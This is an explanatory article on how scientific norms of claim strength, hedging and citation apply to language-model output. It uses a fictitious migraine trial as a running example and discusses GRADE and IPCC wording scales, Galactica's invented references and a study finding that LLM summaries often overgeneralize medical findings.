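# Norms of scientific communication for language models: claim strength, hedging and citation

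## What are the norms of scientific writing, and why hold a language model to them?

Under the norms of scientific communication, authors should claim no more than the evidence supports, say what remains uncertain, and cite works that exist and that contain what the authors attribute to them. People developed these norms for writing to one another, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarize papers, rewrite abstracts and draft literature reviews. Researchers have begun to judge this output by the same norms.

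Suppose a clinic enrols 120 women aged 40 to 60 who have migraine, randomly assigns half to a new tablet and half to a placebo, and counts their migraine days for 12 weeks. The women on the tablet have on average 1.2 fewer migraine days a month than those on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 2.3. (Over many repeated trials, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true effect.) Women who slept longer also had fewer migraine days, but the researchers did not assign hours of sleep. They conclude: "In women aged 40 to 60, the tablet may reduce migraine days over 12 weeks. Women who slept longer had fewer migraine days."

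The clinic, the tablet and the numbers are all fictitious, and so are these four faulty reports of the result:

| Faulty report | The fault |
|---|---|
| "The tablet may reduce migraine days in adults." | The scope has widened. Men, younger and older women, and any length of treatment have slipped in. |
| "In women aged 40 to 60, the tablet reduces migraine days over 12 weeks." | The writer has dropped "may", although the interval reaches almost to zero. |
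| "Sleeping longer prevents migraine in women aged 40 to 60." | An association has turned into a cause. Migraine may keep women awake, or stress may bring on both. |
| "A larger trial in men confirmed the result," with a reference to two real headache researchers and a real journal. | No such trial exists. |

All four read smoothly, and a reader who has not seen the trial has no means of telling them from careful sentences.

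The first three faults raise claim strength, or how much a sentence asserts. Claim strength has four dimensions, which are scope (the people, things, times and conditions that the claim covers), certainty, causality and recommendation. Telling women with migraine to take the tablet, for example, would strengthen the claim by adding a recommendation. Hedges are words or phrases, such as "may", that lower the writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters, such as "clearly" or "proves", raise it. The fourth fault concerns citation. A cited work must exist and must contain the claim it is cited for.

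A writer can also claim too little. "The tablet might conceivably have some effect, although many women left the trial early" obscures the result. If no woman left early, the sentence also adds an ungrounded qualification, which is a doubt that nothing in the material supports.

### What counts as adequate evidence

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known general statement of the rule behind these examples. In a 1975 essay, he described conversation as a cooperative activity with an accepted purpose, and he sorted the expectations that make it work into four categories. Under quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under relation they should be relevant, and under manner they should be clear. Under quality, they should try to say what is true. They should not say what they believe to be false, and Grice adds, "Do not say that for which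 you lack adequate evidence."

That last clause matters most in science. The writer who stretched the migraine result to all adults may sincerely believe the claim, and it may even be true, but a result from 120 women aged 40 to 60 is too little evidence for it.

The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry notes that a speaker may have to choose between telling the listener less than the listener wants and saying something without sufficient evidence. A patient who asks whether the tablet works wants a yes or a no. The answer "The evidence is limited" is safe under the maxim of quality but gives the patient far too little information to satisfy the maxim of quantity. A norm that penalised only overclaiming would therefore favour writers and models that never say anything definite.

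Grice also said little about what makes evidence "adequate". The linguistics course notes *The Gricean maxims* explain that a surgeon in an operating room needs strong evidence to say that a bone is out of line by three degrees, while a contestant on a television quiz may answer on much less. Neither speaker breaks the maxim, because the purpose of the talk determines how much evidence is enough. To apply the maxim to scientific talk, we therefore have to say what its purpose is.

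Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then at the University of Edinburgh, and Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, took up that task for chatbots in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They first observe that no single test of truth fits everything a speaker says. An assertion succeeds if it matches the world, but advice has to connect means to an end that the listener has reason to pursue. (This explains why recommendation deserves its own dimension. Even if the migraine trial established the tablet's effect beyond doubt, it would not settle whether a given woman should take it, because that also depends on which side effects she would put up with.) They then accept Grice's maxims as broadly valid and argue that what the maxims require in each domain of conversation depends on that domain's goals.

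On their account, the goals of science are to explain things (how clouds form), predict them (the structure of a protein) and control them (by developing medicines, for instance). These goals depend on reliable knowledge, so people in scientific discussions value fit with the evidence, simplicity, internal coherence, consistency with other knowledge, and accurate prediction. These ideals can conflict. For example, a straight line drawn through a large set of data is easier to understand than a complicated curve but fits less well, so a scientist has to decide how to balance simplicity against fit.

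*In conversation with AI* (2022), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's short summary of their own work, sets a fairly strict norm for a model that assists scientists. The model should state only what sufficient evidence confirms, or else qualify the statement with the relevant confidence interval. In their example, an agent should call Proxima Centauri, 4.246 light years away, the closest star to Earth only after checking the claim against the facts. The claim would fail that check because the Sun is closer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel left out the limit on scope, "after the Sun", even though they were writing about this very subject. People who know a field often omit such limits because their readers supply them.

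How much a writer may leave out depends on the genre. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the journal article as the strictest case, where most claims need a citation and the language is precise and avoids simplification. A school textbook may simplify, because its goal is to give beginners a basic understanding and it defends no new claim. Scientists talking informally may share untested hunches. One of the migraine researchers can say over coffee that she would bet on the tablet working in men, but it would be an overgeneralization to state in the abstract that it does. Anyone who judges that a model has claimed too much therefore has to specify which genre the model was writing in, and for whom.

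Even within one genre, the evidence alone does not settle the threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw on an old argument in the philosophy of science that no amount of data completely verifies a hypothesis. On this argument, a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is sufficient, and that decision rightly depends on how bad a mistake would be. If regulators demand overwhelming evidence before declaring a chemical toxic, they will seldom condemn a safe one, which benefits producers, but they will more often allow a dangerous one, which harms consumers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that a model should be able to spell out such value judgements when a user needs them.

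Their account is a philosophical proposal without experimental evidence, and they call their own survey of the norms impressionistic. They also limit the account to English and, for science, to a conversation between a human expert and an artificial one. That setting is more forgiving than one in which a patient asks a chatbot about a migraine tablet, because the patient cannot fill in the limits that an answer leaves out.

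### How a model comes to write like a scientist

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before. In fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples or rewards, such as answers that human raters preferred, and some developers also train it towards written rules of conduct. A developer may then connect the model to a search system that retrieves documents and places them in the model's input, so that it can draw on them as well as on its weights. Pretraining by itself favours likely continuations, and a sentence about migraine in a medical paper is often followed by a confident finding or a reference.

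Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of what can follow is Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, presented it as a language model that could store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge. They trained it on a selected corpus of 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from about 48 million papers, because they expected cleaner text to make a better scientific model than a crawl of the web. They marked every reference in the training text so that a user could give the model a passage and have it predict the work to cite there. They reported that the model did this better than search systems tuned for the same task. They also compared how often the predicted works and the true ones appeared in the corpus, and found that smaller versions of the model were biased towards much-cited papers, but that this bias shrank as the model grew.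 They used Galactica to suggest missing citations for their own paper.

The public demonstration lasted three days. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that scientists who tried it found wrong summaries, including some that credited real authors with papers that do not exist. Vice also quotes a Twitter thread by Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who wrote, "Grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science." Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that some prompts produced racist or sexist output.

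A year later, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that the model had been a research project and that the public had wrongly expected a product for writing papers. She also said that its scientific training made Galactica invent less than other models of its time, but the article gives no figures to support this. Even if she is right, that would not make up for the demonstration's failures. Taylor and colleagues had already written that a model that stores knowledge in its weights may blend pieces of information, and that retrieval would probably remain necessary for fine-grained facts. A reference is such a fact, because the names, year and title must all belong to the same work. Galactica is only one model from 2022, so it is little evidence of how often current models fail, but it shows that a model trained on scientific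 papers can learn the style of scientific writing without reliably following its norms.

### Does a model assert anything?

Somebody may object that a language model doesn't assert anything. On the usual view, a speaker who asserts something commits to its truth and can be blamed if it proves false, but a language model has no reputation to lose. It is also disputed whether a model has beliefs, and Grice's maxim of quality is about what the speaker *believes* to be false. If a model asserts nothing, then Galactica's false references broke no norm of assertion and were just strings of text that people should have known better than to trust.

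Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept much of this. They hold that existing chatbots are not moral agents who can bear responsibility for what they say, and they take no position on whether such systems could have minds. But they draw the narrower conclusion that a model with no lasting memory and no means of acting should probably avoid promises, and that there is reason for caution about a model that professes anger. These concerns don't extend to statements of fact. If a user asks about the weather in London and the model outputs "It's raining", the sentence is true if it is raining there and false if it isn't, regardless of what happens inside the model.

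The stronger reply is that a woman who reads that the tablet prevents migraine will rely on the sentence as she would on a doctor's leaflet, and will be misled just as much if it is wrong. Pineau gave this reason for taking down the demonstration, saying that Meta did not want people misled into using it. A thermometer that reads two degrees high is a bad one, even though it asserts nothing. The second half of Grice's maxim also applies to a language model, because one can compare a sentence with the available evidence without asking what its author believed. The objection is right about blame, however. If a false reference ends up in a medical guideline, the people responsible are those who built the system, offered it for that purpose or published its output unchecked.

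### Faithful to the source, or in proportion to the evidence

A text can be judged against its source or against the evidence. Faithfulness means that the text agrees with the source it reports, whether or not the source is right. Proportion to the evidence means that the strength of a claim matches what the data support. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel touch on faithfulness in a footnote, where they say that a summarization system does well if its summary is accurate. They treat this as a requirement in addition to the ideals of the domain.

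The migraine authors were careful, so a faithful summary of their abstract is also proportionate to the evidence. Suppose they had instead ended it with "The tablet is an effective long-term treatment for migraine," based on the same 12 weeks of data from women aged 40 to 60, with an interval that nearly touches zero. A model that repeats this sentence is faithful to the source but claims far more than the evidence supports. A second model writes, "The authors conclude that the tablet may reduce migraine days over 12 weeks in women aged 40 to 60." That claim is about right for the evidence, but the summary misreports the authors' conclusion, and readers can't tell from it how far the authors overreached.

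A summary can meet both standards if it separates the authors' claims from the model's own assessment. For example, it could say that the authors call the tablet an effective long-term treatment, but that their trial lasted 12 weeks and enrolled only women aged 40 to 60. The model then has to appraise the study as well as report it, and if it does this badly, it will add doubts the study does not deserve.

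The word "overgeneralization" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean claiming more than the source claims or more than the evidence supports. The model that repeated the authors' sentence did only the second. An evaluator who compares a summary only with the abstract can catch departures from what the authors said but will miss the authors' own exaggerations. To catch those, the evaluator has to read the methods and results and decide how strong a claim they support.

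## How strongly may a writer state a finding?

A study's methods and results limit each dimension of claim strength separately. The scope of a claim depends on whom the researchers sampled, whether it can be causal depends on their design, and its certainty depends on how precise and trustworthy their estimate is. A recommendation also needs information that the study may not contain. Medicine and climate science have both turned some of these limits into wording rules, which a writer can apply to the invented migraine trial.

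### Scope

A writer may claim a result for the kinds of people, doses, settings and times that the researchers studied, and needs a reason to extend it to any others. The systematic review *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (2024) uses smokers to illustrate two ways researchers can break this rule. After studying 100 American smokers, they may draw a conclusion about "smokers". Or they may have studied only American men and call the sample itself "smokers", so that readers never learn that it included no women. The second fault is harder to catch because the conclusion matches the description of the sample. "One hundred and twenty adults with migraine took part" would be true of the migraine trial, but it would likewise hide which adults were left out.

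No writer can list every limit, however. In *Generalization Bias in Science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) calculate that if 100 people all differ from one another in some way, a claim might hold for any of 2^100 subsets of them, which is more than 10^30. Grouping people by a few yes-or-no traits reduces the number, but it still grows quickly. Three traits make 8 subgroups and so 2^8 = 256 possible scopes, while five traits make 32 subgroups and more than four billion possible scopes. Writers have to leave most limits out, so the rule can only require those that there is reason to think matter. For migraine, these include sex and age, since hormones affect it, but presumably not the weekday on which the women enrolled.

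Tense also affects how strong a claim sounds. "The tablet reduced migraine days" reports what happened in the trial, while "The tablet reduces migraine days" is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 432 people and two chatbots, the latter in 100 sessions, rate 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. Across all these raters, past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied and 0.05 points higher on credibility. The gain in credibility is tiny, but writers have little reason to fear that the narrower wording will make readers believe them less.

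### Causality

A writer may say that one thing changes another only if the research rules out other explanations. The migraine trial assigned the tablet at random, so the two groups differed at the start only by chance. The claim about sleep is not based on random assignment.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, ranked statements about causes on a seven-step scale: "no statement", "no relation", "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases". "Might increase" ranks above "linked to" because it is still a causal claim, though a less certain one. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, cite earlier research in which readers did not consistently distinguish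 "associated", "linked" and "might", so an editor who swaps one of these for another probably changes little for most readers.

The rule allows causal language even without a randomised trial. Epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke, but they had many studies of different kinds, whereas the migraine researchers have one correlation in 120 women.

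### Certainty

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, but not whether the study was sound. If many women on the placebo in a migraine trial stopped keeping their diaries, the interval could be narrow and still miss the true effect.

Medical reviewers often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to grade precision and quality together. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Reviewers lower the grade for risk of bias, imprecision, conflicting results between studies, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They also lower it for indirectness, when the people or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question.

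*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives wording for each level of certainty in the evidence. At high certainty, the reviewer writes that a treatment "reduces" the outcome, at moderate certainty that it "probably" or "likely" does, and at low certainty that it "may" or that "the evidence suggests" it does. At very low certainty, the reviewer writes that the evidence is "very uncertain". Other phrases describe the size of the effect, from "a large reduction" to "little to no difference".

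The stated size of an effect comes from the best estimate, not the confidence interval, because the interval's width already counts towards the certainty grade. In one example, a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and a change of one point is important. If certainty is low, the writer should say that the treatment "may increase quality of life", not that it has "no effect", even though the interval includes zero.

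If the migraine trial was well run and is the only evidence, reviewers would start it at high certainty, as they do any randomised trial. They would take off one level for imprecision, because the interval runs from 0.1 days a month, which nobody would notice, to 2.3, which many women would welcome. They might take off a second because 120 women are few. If they regard one day a month as the smallest difference that matters, the result is "The tablet probably reduces migraine days slightly" after one downgrade, or "The tablet may reduce migraine days slightly" after two. The paper's "may" is therefore defensible and on the cautious side. The wording also depends on what the reviewers judge to matter to patients. If they had set the smallest important difference at one and a half days, the same data at low certainty would give "The tablet may result in little to no difference in migraine days".

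Under grading, a writer may extend a claim to new people but has to state it with less certainty. For men, the evidence is indirect as well as imprecise, so reviewers who had already rated the certainty as low would lower their rating to very low and write that the evidence is very uncertain about the tablet's effect in men.

Experts disagree about some of these words. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 91 people outside their project, most of them specialists in reviews or guidelines. Of these, 57% found "suggests" unacceptable for low-certainty evidence and 52% rejected "likely". Some objected that "may" could mean "may or may not". Santesso's group still kept "may" and "suggests" for low certainty.

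Climate scientists define their words by probability instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used the following scale in its Fifth Assessment Report, which the website GreenFacts reproduces:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
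| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | >50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 99% is also "likely". Under Grice's maxim of quantity, however, a writer who knows that the probability is 99% should use the narrower term. A Canadian climate assessment that adopted the scale adds in *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* that the categories have fuzzy boundaries.

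A writer who calls the migraine tablet's benefit "likely" has to specify how large a benefit, because the probability depends on the size. Suppose that chance was the only source of error in the trial and that nobody had any prior opinion about the tablet. The interval is 2.2 days wide, which gives a standard error of 2.2 / (2 × 1.96), or about 0.56. The probability that the tablet reduces migraine days at all is then about 98%, or "extremely likely". The probability that it reduces them by at least one day a month is about 64%, or "more likely than not", and for at least two days it is about 8%, or "very unlikely".

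The probability also depends on prior opinion. Somebody who expected two in three such tablets to change the count by less than half a day in either direction would put the probability of any reduction at about 92% and of a full day's reduction at about 10%. A probability alone doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is, so IPCC authors rate that separately as confidence, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. They judge confidence by the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and by the degree of agreement. One small trial is limited evidence, and with no second trial to compare it with, confidence would be low.

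"Likely" means moderate certainty in a GRADE review and a probability of at least 66% in a climate report. Language models learn from both kinds of text, and people read both.

### Recommendation

A panel deciding whether to recommend a tablet that reduces migraine days by 1.2 has to weigh that benefit against nausea, cost and the alternatives, and consider how much patients care about each. GRADE panels therefore rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A writer should make a recommendation only when the source material covers these other considerations, and otherwise report only the effect.

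A writer can also give advice without using the word "should". Sumner and colleagues distinguish implicit advice (the findings "suggest" that some age is the best time to prevent obesity) from explicit advice to professionals and explicit advice to the reader. Much advice depends on a causal claim. "Women with migraine should get more sleep" follows from the correlation in the trial only if sleep prevents migraine.

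A warning may need less certainty than a recommendation. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) point out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that risk depends on both probability and consequence. They encourage authors to report on the tails of a distribution, because even an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large, persistent, widespread or irreversible. If two women on the tablet had developed liver damage, two cases would be too few to prove anything, but the abstract should still report them.

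### What hedges do, and where they go

On the GRADE and IPCC scales, a hedge measures doubt. The applied linguist Ken Hyland described hedging as more social in a 1996 study of 26 molecular biology articles. He started from the premise that a claim becomes scientific knowledge only when other scientists accept it. They may reject it because it doesn't fit the facts, or because the writer has left them no room to judge for themselves.

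Some hedges make a claim more accurate. "About 1.2 days" and "under these conditions" show how closely a description fits the facts, and "probably" shows how sure the writer is. Other hedges protect the writer. "The data indicate that the tablet works" leaves the authors unmentioned, which limits the damage to them if the claim turns out to be wrong. Hedges such as "we propose" and "one explanation is" present the claim as an opinion that colleagues may dispute. One hedge can serve all these purposes at once, and a reader of the migraine abstract cannot tell which of them its "may" serves.

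Of the reasons for hedging, only accuracy applies to a language model without complication. A model has no reputation to protect, and if its developers train it to hedge to avoid complaints, it will also attach "may" to well-established findings, and the word will carry no information. Hedging to invite disagreement works between specialists, but a patient has no data of her own with which to disagree. The reason for the doubt, such as "in one small trial", would help her more than "may".

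This may explain why, when Peters and colleagues asked how to report a statistically significant effect of medium size, 64% of the human respondents chose "This study suggests that…" and 6% chose the bare generic. One respondent complained that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that". With "This study suggests", readers at least know where the claim comes from. The specialists who disliked "suggests" in the GRADE survey were judging it as a label for weak evidence, so the phrase does not have one agreed strength.

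A hedge weakens only the part of the sentence it attaches to. "The tablet may reduce migraine days" puts the effect in doubt. "The tablet reduces migraine days, perhaps by calming the nerves around blood vessels" states the effect as fact and hedges only the mechanism. In "The tablet reduces migraine days by roughly one a month", only the size is approximate. In "Sleeping longer, which may also lower stress, prevents migraine", the "may" applies only to stress, so the sentence still makes an unsupported causal claim about migraine.

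The placement of the hedge also explains why "The tablet may reduce migraine days in adults" is still faulty. A reader will more naturally take "may" to mean that the trial was inconclusive for everybody, even if the writer meant it to cover the doubt about men. The reader will not learn that the researchers never tested a man. Counting hedges to measure caution would give this sentence the same score as the researchers' own.

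### How well people keep the rules

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people don't meet in practice. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles they were based on and 668 related news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the article, made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, or drew a conclusion about people from research on animals, cells or simulations when the article did not. Bratton and colleagues, an overlapping team, repeated the analysis with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

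| | Exaggerated advice | Exaggerated causal claim | Exaggerated inference to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases, 2011 | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| Press releases, 2014–15 | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| News after an exaggerated release, 2011 | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News after other releases, 2011 | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| News after an exaggerated release, 2014–15 | 49% | 82% | 72% |
| News after other releases, 2014–15 | 60% | 16% | 9% |

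News stories seldom exaggerated causal claims or inference to humans unless the university's press release had done so. Both studies are observational, so they cannot show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. The link for advice disappeared in the second study, and Bratton and colleagues doubt their own definition of exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, the coders had to count the warning as exaggerated advice. A plausible cause of the drop in exaggerated inference to humans is that, from 2014, most of these universities signed an agreement to mention animal research openly in their press releases.

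Exaggerated press releases did not attract significantly more coverage in either study, although a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that they were 1.5 times more likely to reach the news. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) later reported an improvement. Consistent with their own research, they used "following" in the title to avoid claiming that the academic study caused the improvement.

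All these figures use the journal article as the baseline, so they leave out exaggeration in the article itself. The same is true of the software for detecting exaggerated press releases that Wright describes in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022). Research on spin suggests that this is a large omission. Spin is reporting that makes results look better than they are, which authors can do, for example, by stressing a secondary outcome that happened to come out well. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2010) examined 72 reports of randomised trials whose main outcome had not reached statistical significance, and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts. Another study, which Sumner and colleagues cite, examined 41 news stories about trials and found only four that had spin when the journal abstract had none.

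Scientists also often draw broader conclusions than their evidence supports. Peters and colleagues gather several counts, mostly from psychology. In one review of a leading journal, about 94% of the studies had sampled only people in Western countries, but 76% drew general conclusions. In another review, 89% of 1,149 articles used at least one generic, and authors with small samples used them as readily as authors with large ones. A third found that 62.5% of policy statements by scientific organisations overgeneralized findings, for example from aggression in the laboratory to violence in the world.

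Peters and colleagues explain the pattern by a generalization bias, an automatic tendency to extend results unless something checks it. In one experiment they cite, people who heard that 30% of an imaginary species had some feature tended to accept the general statement that the species had it. When they heard the general statement first, they expected more than 90% of the species to have the feature. Peters and colleagues think an unintended tendency is more likely than ignorance or fraud, because scientists know the textbook warnings about small and unusual samples and presumably don't mean to mislead. They infer this from published papers and call for experiments on scientists, whom the imaginary-species experiment did not test. They also accept that pressure to publish encourages overgeneralization, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of the bias.

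Some philosophers argue that scientific generics carry an unspoken "other things being equal", so writers who use them haven't overgeneralized. Peters and colleagues answer that this defence would excuse any claim that failed to hold elsewhere, and that the whole difficulty is identifying which other things must be equal. The defence is somewhat convincing when the readers are specialists, who can often fill in the limits, but much less so when they are reading a press release or a chatbot's answer as non-specialists.

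### How much evidence is enough?

None of these rules sets how much evidence a writer needs to change "may" to "does". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw on the argument that this threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, which Richard Rudner put in its classic form in 1953. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of such mistakes inductive risk. Rudner held that scientists cannot leave others to judge how bad a mistake would be, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of scientists' work.

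Suppose a claim has probability p of being true, and acting on it brings a benefit B if it is true and a loss C if it is false. Acting does more good than harm on average when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C). If a wasted packet of tablets costs as much as a successful one is worth, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly calling the tablet safe in pregnancy would do 99 times as much harm as rightly calling it safe does good, the threshold is 99%.

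Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted that 98% is the right figure, so the same decision arises one step earlier. Heather Douglas (2000) showed that it can arise as early as classifying the data. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which contained tumours. A pathologist risks raising a false alarm by calling a doubtful slide cancerous, or missing a real danger by calling it clean. The migraine researchers would face the same choice when a woman writes only "bad headache" in her diary. Douglas also argued that scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to demand but not as a substitute for evidence,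 so wanting the tablet to work is not a reason to think it does.

Gregor Betz (2013) proposed that scientists can avoid this problem by hedging a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. This statement comes close to that standard: "In one trial of 120 women, those on the tablet had 1.2 fewer migraine days a month, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.3." But it doesn't much help a woman decide whether to try the tablet.

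A language model that reports science to people outside the field seldom has information about what is at stake for them. The same paragraph about the tablet may reach a woman with two mild attacks a month, a woman who is pregnant and an insurer. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore suits a model better than it suits a laboratory. The model reports the estimate, its uncertainty and the grade of the evidence, and readers weigh the consequences of error for themselves. When the model still has to choose between "may" and "does", Rudner's argument implies that it applies a threshold for sufficient evidence, whether the developers set that threshold deliberately or training produced it by accident. Users can correct for the threshold only if they know about it.

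### Must a published conclusion be true?

Philosophers have proposed truth, justification and belief as conditions for a proper assertion. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) argue that scientists may properly publish conclusions that meet none of these conditions, and that successful science has violated all of them. Their historical example is the physicist William H. Bragg, who argued in the early twentieth century that X-rays consist of particles.

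Dang and Bright's main argument is that researchers collectively find out more if they divide up the possibilities, with some pursuing and defending ideas that the total evidence does not yet favour. If everybody published only what the evidence as a whole justified, minority views would lose their advocates before anyone had tested them properly. Dang and Bright would hold authors to a weaker standard, roughly that they can support a conclusion by the norms of their field. Colleagues then criticise the conclusion, and the community works out over time whether it holds up.

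One objection to Dang and Bright's argument is that doctors and journalists read abstracts too, and spin in a trial report can affect treatment long before the scientific community has settled the question. The argument is more persuasive for theoretical physics than for a trial of a migraine tablet. Even if Dang and Bright are entirely right, the licence they give writers depends on readers who know to treat a published conclusion as one contribution to a debate among experts.

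Experts tend to read conclusions in their field more cautiously than outsiders do. In the ratings that Peters and colleagues collected, psychologists judged research conclusions to apply less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 points out of five, and biomedical researchers by 0.48. Scientists from other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the particular field makes the difference. A model that repeats a conclusion to a patient as plain fact therefore presents a provisional claim as established, even if it copies every word. It has to attribute the claim to its authors and add how far other researchers have tested it, which nobody can learn from a single abstract.

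## Do models broaden research findings when they summarize them?

In the main test so far, most models broadened the findings they summarized, at least with medical research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts. They defined "overgeneralization" as a conclusion broader than the source's, whether or not the evidence would have supported it. Their study therefore tests faithfulness to the source, and its results depend on how they decided that one sentence was broader than another.

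### What the coders counted

Uwe Peters, a philosopher, and Benjamin Chin-Yee, a haematologist and philosopher, collected 200 research abstracts, taking the 25 most recent up to December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four of the journals were medical, such as *The Lancet*, and four were multidisciplinary, such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, because several models received the same abstracts more than once, with different instructions and settings. They wrote another 600 summaries of 100 full articles, all reporting clinical studies, from the medical journals.

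Coders then read the statements of results in each source and each summary, looking for three kinds of shift:

| Shift | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a claim about particular patients to a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin. | LLaMA 3.3: "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" in preventing clots after these operations. |
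| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. | ChatGPT-3.5: coffee "does not significantly increase" early heartbeats. |
| From description to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" for preventing further cardiovascular disease. | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for patients with the disease. |

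The coders classed a text as "generalized" if any statement of results was a generic, used the present tense or made a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. Two people did the coding, and a third, who did not know where each text came from, independently coded 100 texts. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The coders evidently applied the criteria consistently, but that doesn't show that the criteria measure breadth.

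Peters and Chin-Yee report two counts. The first is the number of *specific* overgeneralizations, cases in which a restricted source received a generalized summary. The second, the *overall* count, is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized sources. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts were generalized, and when ChatGPT-4o summarized them after a simple request, 65 of its summaries were. The overall count is therefore 45, but the specific count is 48, because the model also narrowed 3 abstracts. The overall count can hide changes that cancel out. Claude 2 broadened 10 of the full set of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, and Peters and Chin-Yee record its overall count as 0.

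### Results by model

All ten models summarized the medical abstracts. These are the results when the prompt simply asked for a summary:

| Text | Generalized, out of 100 | Overall count | Specific count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 31 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 | 14 |
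| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 | 22 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 | 48 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 | 71 |

For the four oldest models, at the top of the table, Peters and Chin-Yee give specific counts only for all 200 abstracts combined. The range widens with other instructions and settings. LLaMA 3.3 had the highest specific count, 73, when instructed to avoid inaccuracies. Less random output was associated with fewer generalized conclusions.

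The percentages understate how often the worst models broadened a text when they could. Only 80 of the medical abstracts were restricted to begin with and so could be broadened. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of them (89%), ChatGPT-4o 60%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18%. In a regression on all the abstract summaries, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 as for the original abstracts and 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

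That last result is weaker than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40, with a p-value of 0.064. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none.) ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, with a p-value of 0.047, and Peters and Chin-Yee count it among the six models significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalize. But because they were running several analyses, they had set a stricter threshold of 0.025 for this one, which neither model meets. The difference between Claude 2 and LLaMA 3.3 is clear, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differ by only one abstract.

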